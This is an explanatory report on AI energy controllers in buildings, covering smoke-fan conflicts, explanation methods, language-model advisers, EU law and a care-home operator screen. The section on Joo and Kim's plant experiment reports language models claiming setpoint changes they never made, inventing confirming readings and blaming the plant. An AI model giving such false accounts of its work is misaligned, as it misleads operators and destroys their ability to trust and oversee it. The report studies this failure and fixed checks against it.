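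An Australian report, FCRC's *Reliability of stair pressurisation and zone smoke control systems*, uses the term "command fault" for a failure in which a component doesn't work because it receives the wrong signal. Energy software could cause this kind of failure. Often nothing needs repairing, and a maintenance worker who inspected only the fan would find nothing wrong with it.

This evidence shows that smoke control systems often have problems, but not that energy controllers cause many of them. As with ventilation and hot water, the case for a danger from energy controllers is based on how they could cause problems. The danger is still worth guarding against because the protective measures use so little energy.

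Energy software might improve reliability. It already records fan speeds and power every few minutes, and a fan that draws more power each month for the same airflow probably needs attention. The software would have to report the change to someone as well as compensate for it.

### Connecting AI software to fire systems

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the US and abroad published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, and the document counts building management and fire control systems as examples. It says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.

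The guidance also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Taken literally, this would require someone to approve the energy controller's commands, which Google's operators found too much work even when the software only made recommendations. But CISA also suggests using thresholds and independent sensors to determine when to involve a person. In the office, the controller could freely change the fan's speed between 25% and 60%, and a person would have to approve any speed outside that range.

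CISA prefers designs in which equipment sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This is easy to arrange for the fire panel, which can signal an active alarm to the energy controller, so that the controller doesn't learn from the unusual data recorded during the alarm, and accept no commands from it. The shared fan can't be isolated as completely, because the energy controller must send it commands to reduce its energy use.

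CISA also advises logging the AI's actions under their own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. An operator who found a strange value in slot 8 could then tell whether a technician or the energy software wrote it.

Operators need separate rules for changing settings. The 2018 IBC forbids anyone to modify a required fire protection system without the building official's approval, according to the International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*. Lowering the top speed of a fan that also clears smoke should count as a modification, though an energy consultant may see it as an ordinary efficiency measure. Hauf notes that NFPA 92 requires a suitable retest whenever somebody changes a smoke control system. International Fire and Safety Journal's *FIA publishes guidance on BS 5839-1:2025 fire alarm system changes* reports that in Britain even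 a software update to a fire alarm's own equipment now needs certification as a modification.

A controller that retrains itself every night can't go through approval each time. It doesn't need to if retraining changes only the values it writes to slot 14, and if a person has to approve any change to the slot it uses, the fan's limits or the test schedule.

Fire codes have so far concentrated on network security. The 2025 edition of NFPA 72, the American fire alarm code, requires a plan documenting the electronic credentials for equipment that can connect to a network, and owners must review the access logs every year, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*. With a yearly review, a former energy contractor's login could keep working for months. CISA's advice would address some of the gaps in these rules, but it is voluntary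 and written for operators of critical infrastructure, so the owner of an ordinary office block may never read it.

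## Explaining a controller's choice with attributions and language models

An operator can learn from a log that the energy controller turned the heating down at 16:00, but not why or what the occupants lost. Researchers have developed several ways to explain such decisions, but some leave out the safety margin.

### Three kinds of explanation for one decision

Suppose a room is at 21 °C, its lower limit is 20 °C, and it is 6 °C outdoors. The room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, so its 2,500-watt electric radiator holds it at 21 °C by running at 60%. Electricity is expensive until 20:00. At 16:00, an MPC controller cuts the radiator to 20% for four hours. This saves 4 kWh, and the room cools to exactly 20 °C.

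Feature attribution gives each of the controller's inputs a share of the credit for a decision. One common method, SHAP, starts from a typical situation, changes the inputs one by one to their current values, and records how much the decision changes each time. It averages over every possible order, because the order can affect the result. Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the controller's decisions in similar situations.

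On a typical afternoon, it might be 3.5 °C outdoors, with cheaper electricity and the radiator running at 70%. SHAP would then attribute 10 percentage points of the cut from 70% to the milder weather and 40 to the higher price.

The 10-point part of the cut doesn't make the occupants colder, because a room needs less heat in mild weather. The 40-point part leaves the room a degree colder and uses up its whole margin above the limit. An operator can't see this difference in the attribution, because it relates the decision only to its inputs, and the margin is a consequence of the decision.

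A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. For reinforcement learning, the usual form is a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026). But an explanation can also keep the situation the same and change the action, or change the limit. A plain-language account puts any of this into ordinary sentences. For the decision at 16:00, an operator might read:

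| Explanation | What the operator reads | Does it show the lost margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Price lowered the heating by 40 points, outdoor temperature by 10 | No |
| Counterfactual input | Below 25 cents per kWh, the heating would have stayed at 60% | No |
| Counterfactual action | At 60%, the room would have stayed at 21 °C instead of cooling to 20 °C, using 4 kWh more | Yes |
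| Counterfactual limit | With a limit of 20.5 °C, the heating would have run at 40%, using 2 kWh more | Yes |
| Plain language | "The heating is lower because it is mild outside and electricity is expensive" | Only if it includes one of the figures above |

The last sentence is true and would reassure most people, even though the room has moved to its limit. The counterfactual limit shows the operator that loosening the actual limit would save 4 kWh per degree.

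In controlled studies, counterfactuals have improved people's understanding of what a learned controller does, but none of this evidence comes from building operators. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals only in simple settings, such as grid mazes and Atari games. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a user study with videos of simulated motorway driving. The method tested in that study needs a short list of possible actions, whereas a radiator can run at any power.

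### Explaining a battery controller on a German campus

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a mainly office building at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The learned controller charges and discharges a battery alongside solar panels. It doesn't control the heating, so its decisions can't make occupants cold. Its penalty for "unsafe" actions applies to overcharging or draining the battery.

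Six reinforcement learning algorithms were trained on measurements from the summer of 2024. The best one earned €568 over the test period, relative to the existing control. It was then explained in two ways.

As one explanation, Butt and colleagues trained a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the controller. According to the tree, the controller discharges the battery when it is more than 90% full, and otherwise its choice depends on factors such as the electricity price. These rules are easy to follow, but when the researchers used them to run the battery, the profit was only €29, about 5% of what the controller earned.

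The tree's actions were cruder, since it could only charge, discharge or do nothing, and this may explain part of the difference. Even so, an operator who learned the tree would not know most of what made the controller profitable. The explanation also depended on the data. When Butt and colleagues ran the same controller on a simulated building, its tree used only the battery's charge and the solar power.

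The other explanation came from removing one input at a time, training a new controller without it, and comparing the profits. Profit fell to €31 without the electricity price and to €32.50 without humidity. The humidity result is odd for a battery, but humidity may have roughly indicated sunshine or the time of day. A different algorithm earned more without humidity than with it.

This method can help a developer decide which sensors a controller needs. It can't explain why a particular controller acted as it did at 16:00, because every removal produces a new controller. Butt and colleagues decided against SHAP, arguing that its attributions are unstable for reinforcement learning, where decisions depend on one another over time.

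Butt and colleagues judged the explanations using their own knowledge of energy systems. User testing was outside the study's scope, so no operators evaluated the explanations. Butt and colleagues still conclude that the approach increases trust in the controller.

### Language models as advisers

A language model could turn these results into sentences and answer an operator's follow-up questions. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and cooling. Nearly half were about computer models of buildings, which engineers use for design and renovation. Only 15 were about control, and 12 of those were done entirely in simulation.

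Four of the review's 66 studies included a trial in a real building, and none covered sustained use. A single reviewer rated no study as ready for use now, three as close to ready and 63 as research only. Two of the review's authors co-wrote one of those three studies, which they disclose. The review leaves out preprints, and the models that appear most often are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it offers little evidence about the newest systems.

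In the strongest trial of control, a language model chose temperatures in an office with 30 workers for about seven and a half weeks, using sensor data and the workers' feedback. The reported energy saving was 47.9%, and comfort also improved. The trial is weaker evidence for a care home because the model relied on feedback.

For control, Neubauer and colleagues conclude that the language model should only advise, while a physics-based controller such as MPC decides. The model could explain the controller's actions or suggest slow adjustments, but it must not override the solver. They also list a minimum package for any use of language models in building operation:

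| Requirement | Failures it guards against |
|---|---|
| Base answers on trusted documents and logs from the building | Code or building models that run but are wrong |
| Have a person review outputs that could affect safety | Plausible explanations that are untrue |
| Keep fixed safety limits outside the language model | Answers that come too late for control |
| Provide a fallback controller or override that works without the model | Late answers, and dependence on one company's model |
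| Log prompts, sources, outputs and overrides | Unstable reasoning, and model updates that nobody announces |
| Test on data from real buildings before use | Unstable reasoning, and building models that are physically wrong |

Unstable reasoning can be hard to notice. In one study in the review, a model identified nearly every equipment fault correctly but sometimes gave the wrong cause. In another, the recommendations changed from run to run.

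Human review is the package's only protection against untrue explanations, and it is weak. Neubauer and colleagues warn that such explanations are hard to detect without expertise. An experienced controls engineer might notice that an explanation makes no physical sense, but a part-time maintenance manager may have asked for one because they lack that expertise.

### Fixed checks on a language-model agent

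In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change the settings of a working plant at their institute in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, like the equipment that serves industrial dry rooms. It does not serve an occupied building, so the results are evidence about controlling equipment, not about protecting residents.

The model can act only by sending commands through a separate piece of software, which checks each one in the same order:

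1. Is the setpoint on the list that the model may change?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything in the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time?

If a command passes, the software writes the new value and reads it back to confirm the change. It logs every command, accepted or refused. The checks don't use the model's reasons, so a persuasive argument can't get a forbidden command through. As with BACnet's priority for fire commands, the protection works even when the controller misbehaves.

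Joo and Kim had the models raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving it. The models reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Both failures were in temperature runs, and in one the model sent no command for three hours.

The software refused 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint the model was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate is partly due to the test's design, because the models had to learn from refusals which setpoint they could change. But in 11 of the refused commands, the models were following the plant's own sound engineering advice to adjust the chilled-water temperature, which they were not allowed to change, together with a permitted setpoint.

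Nobody changed the plant by hand during the runs, so the third check never had to resolve a conflict with an operator. The checks also depend on someone setting safe limits.

### Reports of changes that never happened

The main objection to language explanations is that a fluent account can misdescribe what the software did and can raise an operator's trust without improving their understanding. The runs also provide evidence for this objection. In at least four of the 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes it had not made.

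In one temperature run, the model sent no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes. For four of them, it also gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

Joo and Kim checked the models' factual claims against the data available at that point in the run. For GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights are public, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run lacked support. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data before every answer, 4% to 19% did. An unsupported claim can still be true, so these are not error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, so it graded its own runs, but the other judge's scores followed a very similar pattern from run to run.

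Joo and Kim's experiment is good evidence that a model's account can be untrue. They did not test whether operators believed the false reports, so the experiment does not show whether such accounts raise people's trust. Such accounts could plausibly do so, since an operator who reads that a change has been confirmed has little reason to check it.

Coherent reasoning isn't conclusive either. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) had five language models control the temperature of a small box with a heater and fans. Each minute, the model chose the settings and explained its choice. The smaller models often gave inconsistent reasoning or wrongly predicted the effects of the heater or fans. The two most capable models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, held the temperature accurately and gave explanations that agreed with the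 physics.

Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is part of its output and may not reflect the process that produced the command. An explanation can be physically sound without being the reason for the command. As models write more coherent explanations, operators will find it harder to tell from the text alone whether an explanation gives the actual reason.

Showing the evidence next to the model's account partly addresses this problem. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) presents each decision as a card with the prompt, the model's data queries, some of the retrieved data, the decision and a short rationale. In Joo and Kim's three-hour run, a similar card that included the command log would have shown that the reports were false, because the log contained no commands.

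Giving a language model access to the right documents may not be enough. In a separate test, Joo and Kim asked four models to interpret readings and diagnose faults from the plant's records. The models avoided the most tempting mistake in 80% of trials when the prompt included a written description of the plant, and in 61% when it included only the names and units of the measurements. When the models had to use a search tool to get the documents, they searched in only 21 of 108 trials. A company could connect a language model to a building's manuals, as Neubauer and colleagues recommend, and still get answers that don't draw on them.

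### Explanations from the optimiser's own numbers

A language model doesn't have to work out the reason for a controller's choice, because an MPC solver already calculates much of what an explanation needs. For every hard limit, the solver can return a multiplier, the limit's shadow price at that moment. A multiplier above zero means that the limit is preventing further savings.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) builds explanations from these multipliers. In one example, the controller starts cooling a greenhouse that is at 22 °C, below its upper limit of 25 °C, because strong sunshine would otherwise raise the temperature to 28 °C. LIME and SHAP typically attribute the decision to current conditions, which doesn't show an operator why a greenhouse still within its limit needs cooling.

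Their method first looks for a safety limit that affects the decision. It then solves the problem again without the chosen action and checks whether the limit would be broken. It considers economic reasons only if it finds no safety reason or predicted violation. It also uses a map of the plant's physical relationships and patterns in past data. A language model puts the result into words only at the end. A fixed template identified the causes about as consistently as the language models did, so a building could have such explanations without using a language model.

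This division of work also means that the language model does no arithmetic, which matters because an operator weighing a degree of warmth against 4 kWh needs those numbers to be right. In *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings*, He and Jazizadeh (2025) tested a home energy assistant with 120 questions and requests. It handled 86% of device-control requests correctly but only 49% of cost estimates.

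The results so far are modest. Naagarajan and colleagues compared the explanations with causes that people had identified. Their main score, 0.478 against 0.311 for LIME, is for the greenhouse. For a building's heating and cooling, the score was 0.394, against 0.324 for a neural network trained to give explanations. They report that two or three days of tuning for a particular plant can raise the score to about 0.88. Experts rated the untuned explanations 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust. These ratings measure opinions of the text, not whether it improved anyone's decisions.

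The method needs access to the optimisation problem, so it doesn't yet work for controllers like the Karlsruhe battery agent. Some learned controllers could still log a useful comparison. Google's BCOOLER, for example, could record the lowest-energy action it rejected and the limit that ruled it out.

The solver also returns no multiplier for soft limits, and designers often make indoor temperature a soft limit. Naagarajan and colleagues handle these cases by solving the problem again without the action. For the room at 16:00, a second solution with the radiator at 60% would show the lost degree whether the limit was hard or soft.

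*InsightBuild* (2025) divides the work similarly. One program identifies the likely causes of an unusual rise in energy use, and a language model describes them to facility managers. This is useful for finding waste, but a saving that leaves a room too cold would not prompt an explanation, because energy use would not rise.

Even an explanation that matches the controller's computation exactly will repeat a faulty sensor's error. It will also omit any limit left out of the problem, because the solver computes no multiplier for it. If a hot-water tank's controller has no hygiene limit, for example, the explanation will cover the energy saved and the temperature of the showers, but not the bacteria that can grow in the tank.

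## European law on automated building control

A law could require a safety limit that a controller's designers left out, or require someone to monitor for the resulting harm. Two European laws partly do this. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the Energy Performance of Buildings Directive requires automation systems in many larger buildings.

Zech and colleagues state twice that the AI Act classifies building AI as low-risk, without citing an article. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, has no such category for buildings. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by their purpose and by what happens when they fail. Zech and colleagues also write that the Act requires logging and human oversight for "certain" building automation systems. Those duties apply only to high-risk systems, so their own paper implies that some building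 controllers are high-risk.

Other systems are outside the Act altogether, because it covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. Xcel's command to its customers' thermostats probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a rule that cuts the airflow after a room has been empty for 15 minutes, because people wrote both in full. The Act doesn't cover such rules even if they make rooms hot or stuffy.

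### When energy software is a safety component

A building controller will usually be high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under Article 3 of the Act, it qualifies if the provider (normally the company that develops the system) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property.

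In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this definition more precise. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An energy optimiser is therefore exempt only if its failures are harmless, however it is marketed.

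The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to heating. Software that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component if its failure leads only to discomfort or higher bills. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance may be one, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A footnote adds that some thermostats could endanger health, particularly that of children and vulnerable people, depending on their design and foreseeable use. The same thermostat could therefore be harmless in an office but a safety component in a care home, which is close to the difference between a comfort limit and a health limit.

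Yet the test can miss the trade-off between energy and safety. Suppose a controller gives comfort a small weight and lets a frail person's bedroom cool to 16 °C because that uses the least energy. Nothing has broken, and the controller is working as designed. The European Commission lists wrong outputs, drift, delays and loss of function as kinds of failure. A court might count a badly chosen weight as one of these failures, but it could also decide that the system worked as intended.

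### Controllers inside regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. The laws cover lifts, machinery, radio equipment, pressure equipment and gas appliances, among others. Buildings are not among the covered products, so cloud software that chooses setpoints for a whole office may not be part of any covered product.

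A smart thermostat with a wireless connection is radio equipment, so it is on the list. However, the European Commission notes that manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves. Under the Omnibus, an independent assessment also doesn't count if a product needs it only for risks such as radio interference. These rules suggest that a thermostat could be a safety component in a care home and still not be high-risk. The draft guidelines don't take the example as far as this conclusion.

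The Omnibus moved machinery, which generally includes fans and chillers, to a part of the list where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and that apply by 2 August 2028. The EU left out Article 26, which sets out the duties of the organisation using the system. A fan with a high-risk controller might therefore come with everything a person needs to supervise it, but the AI Act would not require the building's owner to appoint anyone to do so.

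### Heating networks and data centres

An AI system can also count as high-risk under the Act's Annex III, which lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Commission reads this provision narrowly, so it does not cover every boiler room. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", which a government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one heating company but not at another. Companies needn't tell their suppliers whether they have been designated, and can instead require in the purchase documents that the product meet the high-risk requirements.

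Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One of its examples is fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre, which can process data without an alarm. The European Commission also treats this example as high-risk.

Applied to four building systems, the rules give these results:

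| System | Is it a safety component? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Office temperature optimiser | No, if its failure causes only discomfort | No |
| District-heating controller | Not if it only improves efficiency; unsettled if its failure could cut off the heat | Only if a critical entity uses it |
| Software that can command smoke fans | Yes, if it decides how to respond to smoke | In critical infrastructure, and possibly under the machinery rules |
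| Cooling control in a data centre | Probably not, but unsettled | Only if a critical entity uses it |

The office is the easiest of the four cases and probably the most common, so Zech and colleagues are right about the typical building controller.

A district-heating company pipes hot water from a central plant to many buildings. Software that lowers the water temperature to reduce heat losses is an optimiser. But if it failed in January and the network went cold, it could endanger thousands of people, which under the Omnibus would make it a safety component. Recital 55 supports the opposite conclusion, because a network needs its main controller to function. An article of a law carries more weight than a recital, but the Commission's draft follows the recital, and a malfunction would be less dangerous if the plant could return to written rules or manual control.

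The Commission's electricity examples show that similar software can be classified differently. McCann FitzGerald lists software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it monitors critical functions such as grid stability. The European Commission also describes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and concludes that it lacks a direct safety function. It also excludes from the high-risk category a forecasting system whose errors could affect grid stability, because the link to possible harm is indirect. A heating company could plausibly describe the same piece of software in any of these ways.

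Smoke control is the strangest case, because software that decides which fans to run in a fire clearly has a safety function, yet whether it is high-risk may depend on the building. It would be high-risk in a cloud computing centre run by a critical entity. In an ordinary office block, where people are at least as exposed, it would probably have to qualify as high-risk through the machinery rules, and it is uncertain whether software that commands fans over the building's network is part of a machine.

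There is a good argument that energy software that only shares fans with the fire system falls outside the high-risk category, provided that fire commands always override it. The Commission similarly does not consider software that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines to be high-risk, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The argument would fail if an installer let the energy software take priority over the fire alarm.

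In a data centre, a cooling failure mainly threatens servers. The Act's definition of a safety component covers danger to property, which would include servers. But when the European Union brought dangerous optimisers back into the category, it mentioned only health and safety. The failure of a cooling optimiser like Google's would ruin equipment without hurting anyone, so it fits the definition's reference to property but not the later provision.

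The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the EU adopted the final Omnibus. They are an interpretation and do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision in all of these cases.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is running. Suppose a heating company uses software that detects dangerous pressure in its network and closes valves. The left column paraphrases Article 14, and the examples are invented:

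| The supervisor must be able to | Example in the heating network |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | It recognises burst pipes but misses slow leaks |
| Notice anomalies and malfunctions | A pressure sensor has reported the same value for six hours |
| Stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much | It has been right for a year, and the supervisor still checks a surprising alarm |
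| Interpret its output correctly | A "leak score" of 80 is not an 80% probability |
| Disregard, override or reverse its decisions | The supervisor reopens a valve to keep a hospital warm |
| Interrupt it and bring it to a safe state | The network returns to its written rules |

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. In buildings, the safe state needs particular thought because switching everything off could leave people cold or let smoke spread.

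Operators at Google's cooling plants learned that the software's strange actions usually turned out to be sensible, which can tempt people to rely on it. Article 14 requires designers to help people resist this temptation but doesn't specify how. A warning in the manual is easy to write but may do little to help.

The "deployer", the organisation using the system, does most of the daily work. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A maintenance manager who needs head office's permission to override the controller lacks the necessary authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, make sure any input data under its control is relevant and representative, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it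 must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. That would cover the weeks between a lowered hot-water temperature and a diagnosis of Legionnaires' disease, but not the year between two full tests of a shared smoke control system.

The person who can stop the system works for the deployer. Article 14 doesn't give residents or office staff an override, although an employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace. If a similar law had applied to Xcel's lockout, it would have protected the dispatcher's ability to intervene, but it would not have protected the ability of people in hot homes to turn up their air conditioning.

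A deployer can also become a provider if it uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or builds an agent for one, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A heating company that connected a chatbot to its emergency valves would be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, as if it had developed a product for sale.

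### Deadlines for high-risk systems

These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as those in heating networks, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Union said it did this because technical standards and national authorities were late in arriving.

A supplier that has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Building plant often runs for decades, so a privately owned heating network could run on an exempt controller for many years. It is unclear whether a controller's nightly retraining would eventually count as a significant design change.

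The Act requires much less for controllers that are not high-risk. Since the Omnibus, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people on whom they use it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An office operator might therefore get some training, but the Act gives them no right to a log or a stop button.

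### Automation that must be able to monitor the air

The Energy Performance of Buildings Directive, in its 2024 version (Directive 2024/1275), applies to buildings whether or not their controllers use AI. Article 13 requires an automation and control system in non-residential buildings above a certain size, where this is technically and economically feasible. The size depends on the rated output of the heating or air conditioning, including any ventilation combined with it:

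| Rated output | Automation required by |
|---|---|
| Over 290 kW | 31 December 2024 |
| Over 70 kW | 31 December 2029 |

On the rough assumption that a building needs 50 watts of heating capacity per square metre, 290 kW corresponds to 5,800 m² and 70 kW to 1,400 m². The lower threshold will therefore cover many ordinary schools and small office blocks.

The system must be able to monitor, log and analyse energy use continuously and allow people to adjust that use. It must compare the building's efficiency with a benchmark, detect losses and inform the person responsible for the building about possible improvements. It must also communicate with equipment from different manufacturers. By 29 May 2026, it must also be able to monitor indoor environmental quality.

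The directive defines indoor environmental quality as the result of assessing the indoor conditions that influence occupants' health and wellbeing, using parameters "such as" temperature, humidity, ventilation rate and the presence of contaminants. The words "such as" allow national governments to choose what to measure. One country could require carbon dioxide sensors in every meeting room, while another might accept far fewer measurements. The directive also requires governments to set adequate standards for indoor environmental quality, but it contains no common maximum temperature or minimum airflow.

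The directive requires the system to inform the responsible person about opportunities to save energy, but not about rooms that are too hot or poorly ventilated. A system that recorded 29 °C in a bedroom all afternoon without raising an alarm could still be "capable of monitoring", as the directive requires.

Under the separate rules for homes, new residential buildings and those undergoing major renovation must, where feasible, have electronic monitoring of their systems' efficiency, effective controls and the ability to adjust energy use in response to external signals. Utilities need that last function for demand response. The rules for homes don't require monitoring of indoor environmental quality, so a utility could find European homes easier to control but still have no measure of how hot they get.

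Germany's Buildings Energy Act of 2020 counts nursing homes as residential. A country that applies the directive's distinction between homes and other buildings in this way could leave some of its frailest residents outside the monitoring rule for larger buildings.

A directive takes effect through national law, and governments had until 29 May 2026 to adopt most of this one, which was also the deadline for the monitoring function. Germany had already written the 290 kW threshold into its law. But if a country has missed the deadline for the newer requirements, a private owner there generally does not have to meet them until the country adopts them. An operator needs to check the national rules, which also set the sensor requirements and any limits.

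### What the operator would see

An office of 6,000 m² with a learned temperature controller would probably have to follow the buildings directive but not the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A critical entity's data centre with AI-controlled fire alarms might have to follow both. The table compares what the two laws would make available to an operator:

| Information | Buildings directive | AI Act, if high-risk |
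|---|---|---|
| Energy use and lost efficiency | Required | Not required |
| Temperature, humidity, airflow and contaminants | The system must be able to monitor these in some form | Only as far as supervision needs them |
| The controller's abilities, limits and malfunctions | Not required | Required |
| The energy saved by moving closer to a safety limit | Not required | Not specifically required |
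| Which occupants are especially vulnerable | Not required | Not specifically required |

Neither law requires anyone to measure how much virus is in the air. Separate EU rules on drinking water cover Legionella and rely on risk assessments and water samples, so an operator may see the energy used for hot water on a screen but have to look up the laboratory results in separate files.

The most important gap is that neither law requires the automation system to show operators how the readings are connected. Suppose the office controller reduces the cooling at 14:00 to save 3 kWh, and a meeting room warms from 25 to 28 °C. Under the buildings directive, the system would have to log the lower energy use and be able to record the higher temperature, but it would not have to show the operator that the room warmed because the controller cut cooling to save energy.

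## An operator's screen for one hot afternoon in a care home

A designer can show an energy saving and its effect on each room on one screen, even where the law doesn't require it. In an invented example, a care home has 20 bedrooms and it is 34 °C outdoors. At 15:00, the controller proposes to save energy by letting the bedrooms warm from 24 °C to 27 °C between 16:00 and 19:00. The maintenance manager has an hour to accept, change or refuse the plan.

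An ordinary bedroom in this home needs 1,000 watts of cooling to stay at 24 °C, and 50 watts less for each degree above that. With the cooling off, the room reaches 27 °C in about two hours. The plant removes 3 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity it uses, so cooling all the bedrooms normally takes 20 kWh between 16:00 and 19:00.

Two bedrooms need more care. The resident of Room 7 has heart failure. Room 12 is under the roof and faces west. From 17:00 until the house next door shades it at 19:00, the sun heats the room faster than its cooling unit can cool it.

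The home has a comfort limit of 26 °C and a health limit of 28 °C. The nurse has lowered the health limit to 26 °C for Room 7. The controller's settings include none of these limits, only a cap of 27 °C on every bedroom's setpoint. A stricter home might choose a health limit of 26 °C for everybody, which the trial by Meade and colleagues supports. The trial tested no temperatures between 26 and 31 °C, so whether to allow a few hours at 27 °C remains a matter of judgement.

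### The worst room first

The top of the screen shows how close each room would come to its health limit:

| Room | Now | Highest forecast | Health limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24.0 °C | 29.6 °C | 28 °C | −1.6 °C |
| 7 | 24.0 °C | 27.0 °C | 26 °C | −1.0 °C |
| 18 others | 24.0 °C | 27.0 °C | 28 °C | 1.0 °C |

The margin is the limit minus the highest forecast temperature. Sorting the rooms by temperature would leave Room 7 among 18 others at 27 °C, although its resident is at greater risk. The average over all the bedrooms, about 27.1 °C, would show neither problem.

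The list can still be wrong. A sensor beside a cool corridor may read two degrees below the air around the bed. If a room's sensor has failed, its margin can't be calculated, and many programs would put the room at the bottom of the list or leave it out. The room belongs at the top, marked "unknown".

### What the limit costs

Below the margins, the screen shows which limit prevents further savings, along with its shadow price. For the controller's plan, this is the 27 °C cap. The software recalculates the plan with the cap at 28 °C and compares the results. With the higher cap, the home would save 4 kWh more by 19:00, but only 0.8 kWh more by midnight.

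The two figures differ because the plant has to cool the rooms again in the evening. Under the plan, an ordinary bedroom needs no cooling for nearly two hours and then 850 watts for the last hour. This saves 0.7 kWh of electricity per room, or about 14 kWh for the home. After 19:00, the plant uses 11 kWh more than usual to bring the rooms back to 24 °C, so the saving by midnight is only 3 kWh. A screen that shows only the saving up to 19:00 therefore overstates the energy saving almost fivefold. The plan may still make sense if electricity is much more expensive before 19:00.

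Raising the nurse's limit for Room 7 from 26 °C to 27 °C would save 0.2 kWh by 19:00, but that saving would shrink to less than 0.05 kWh by midnight, about what a kettle uses in a minute.

A shadow price accounts for energy but not occupant safety, so a high one can look like a reason to loosen a limit. Limits that aren't currently restricting the system have a shadow price of zero, but they can still matter.

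### Three choices instead of a curve

An engineer could draw the whole frontier, but the manager needs to choose something the building can do by 16:00. The screen therefore offers three plans:

| Plan | Saved by 19:00 | Saved by midnight | Highest in Room 7 | Highest in Room 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every bedroom at 24 °C | 0 | 0 | 24.0 °C | 27.4 °C |
| Warm 18 bedrooms, keep Rooms 7 and 12 at 24 °C | 13 kWh | 2.6 kWh | 24.0 °C | 27.4 °C |
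| Warm every bedroom to 27 °C | 14 kWh | 2.9 kWh | 27.0 °C | 29.6 °C |

Room 12 warms up in all three cases, but it ends two degrees cooler if it starts the evening at 24 °C. Excluding the two vulnerable residents' rooms keeps about 90% of the energy saving.

Whoever picks the three plans strongly influences the decision, because the manager can choose only from the plans shown. These leave out the obvious compromise, warming every bedroom to 26 °C. It would save only 9 kWh by 19:00 and still take Room 12 to 28.8 °C, but it would be better for the other 18 residents. The screen should let the manager enter a different plan and see the same columns for it.

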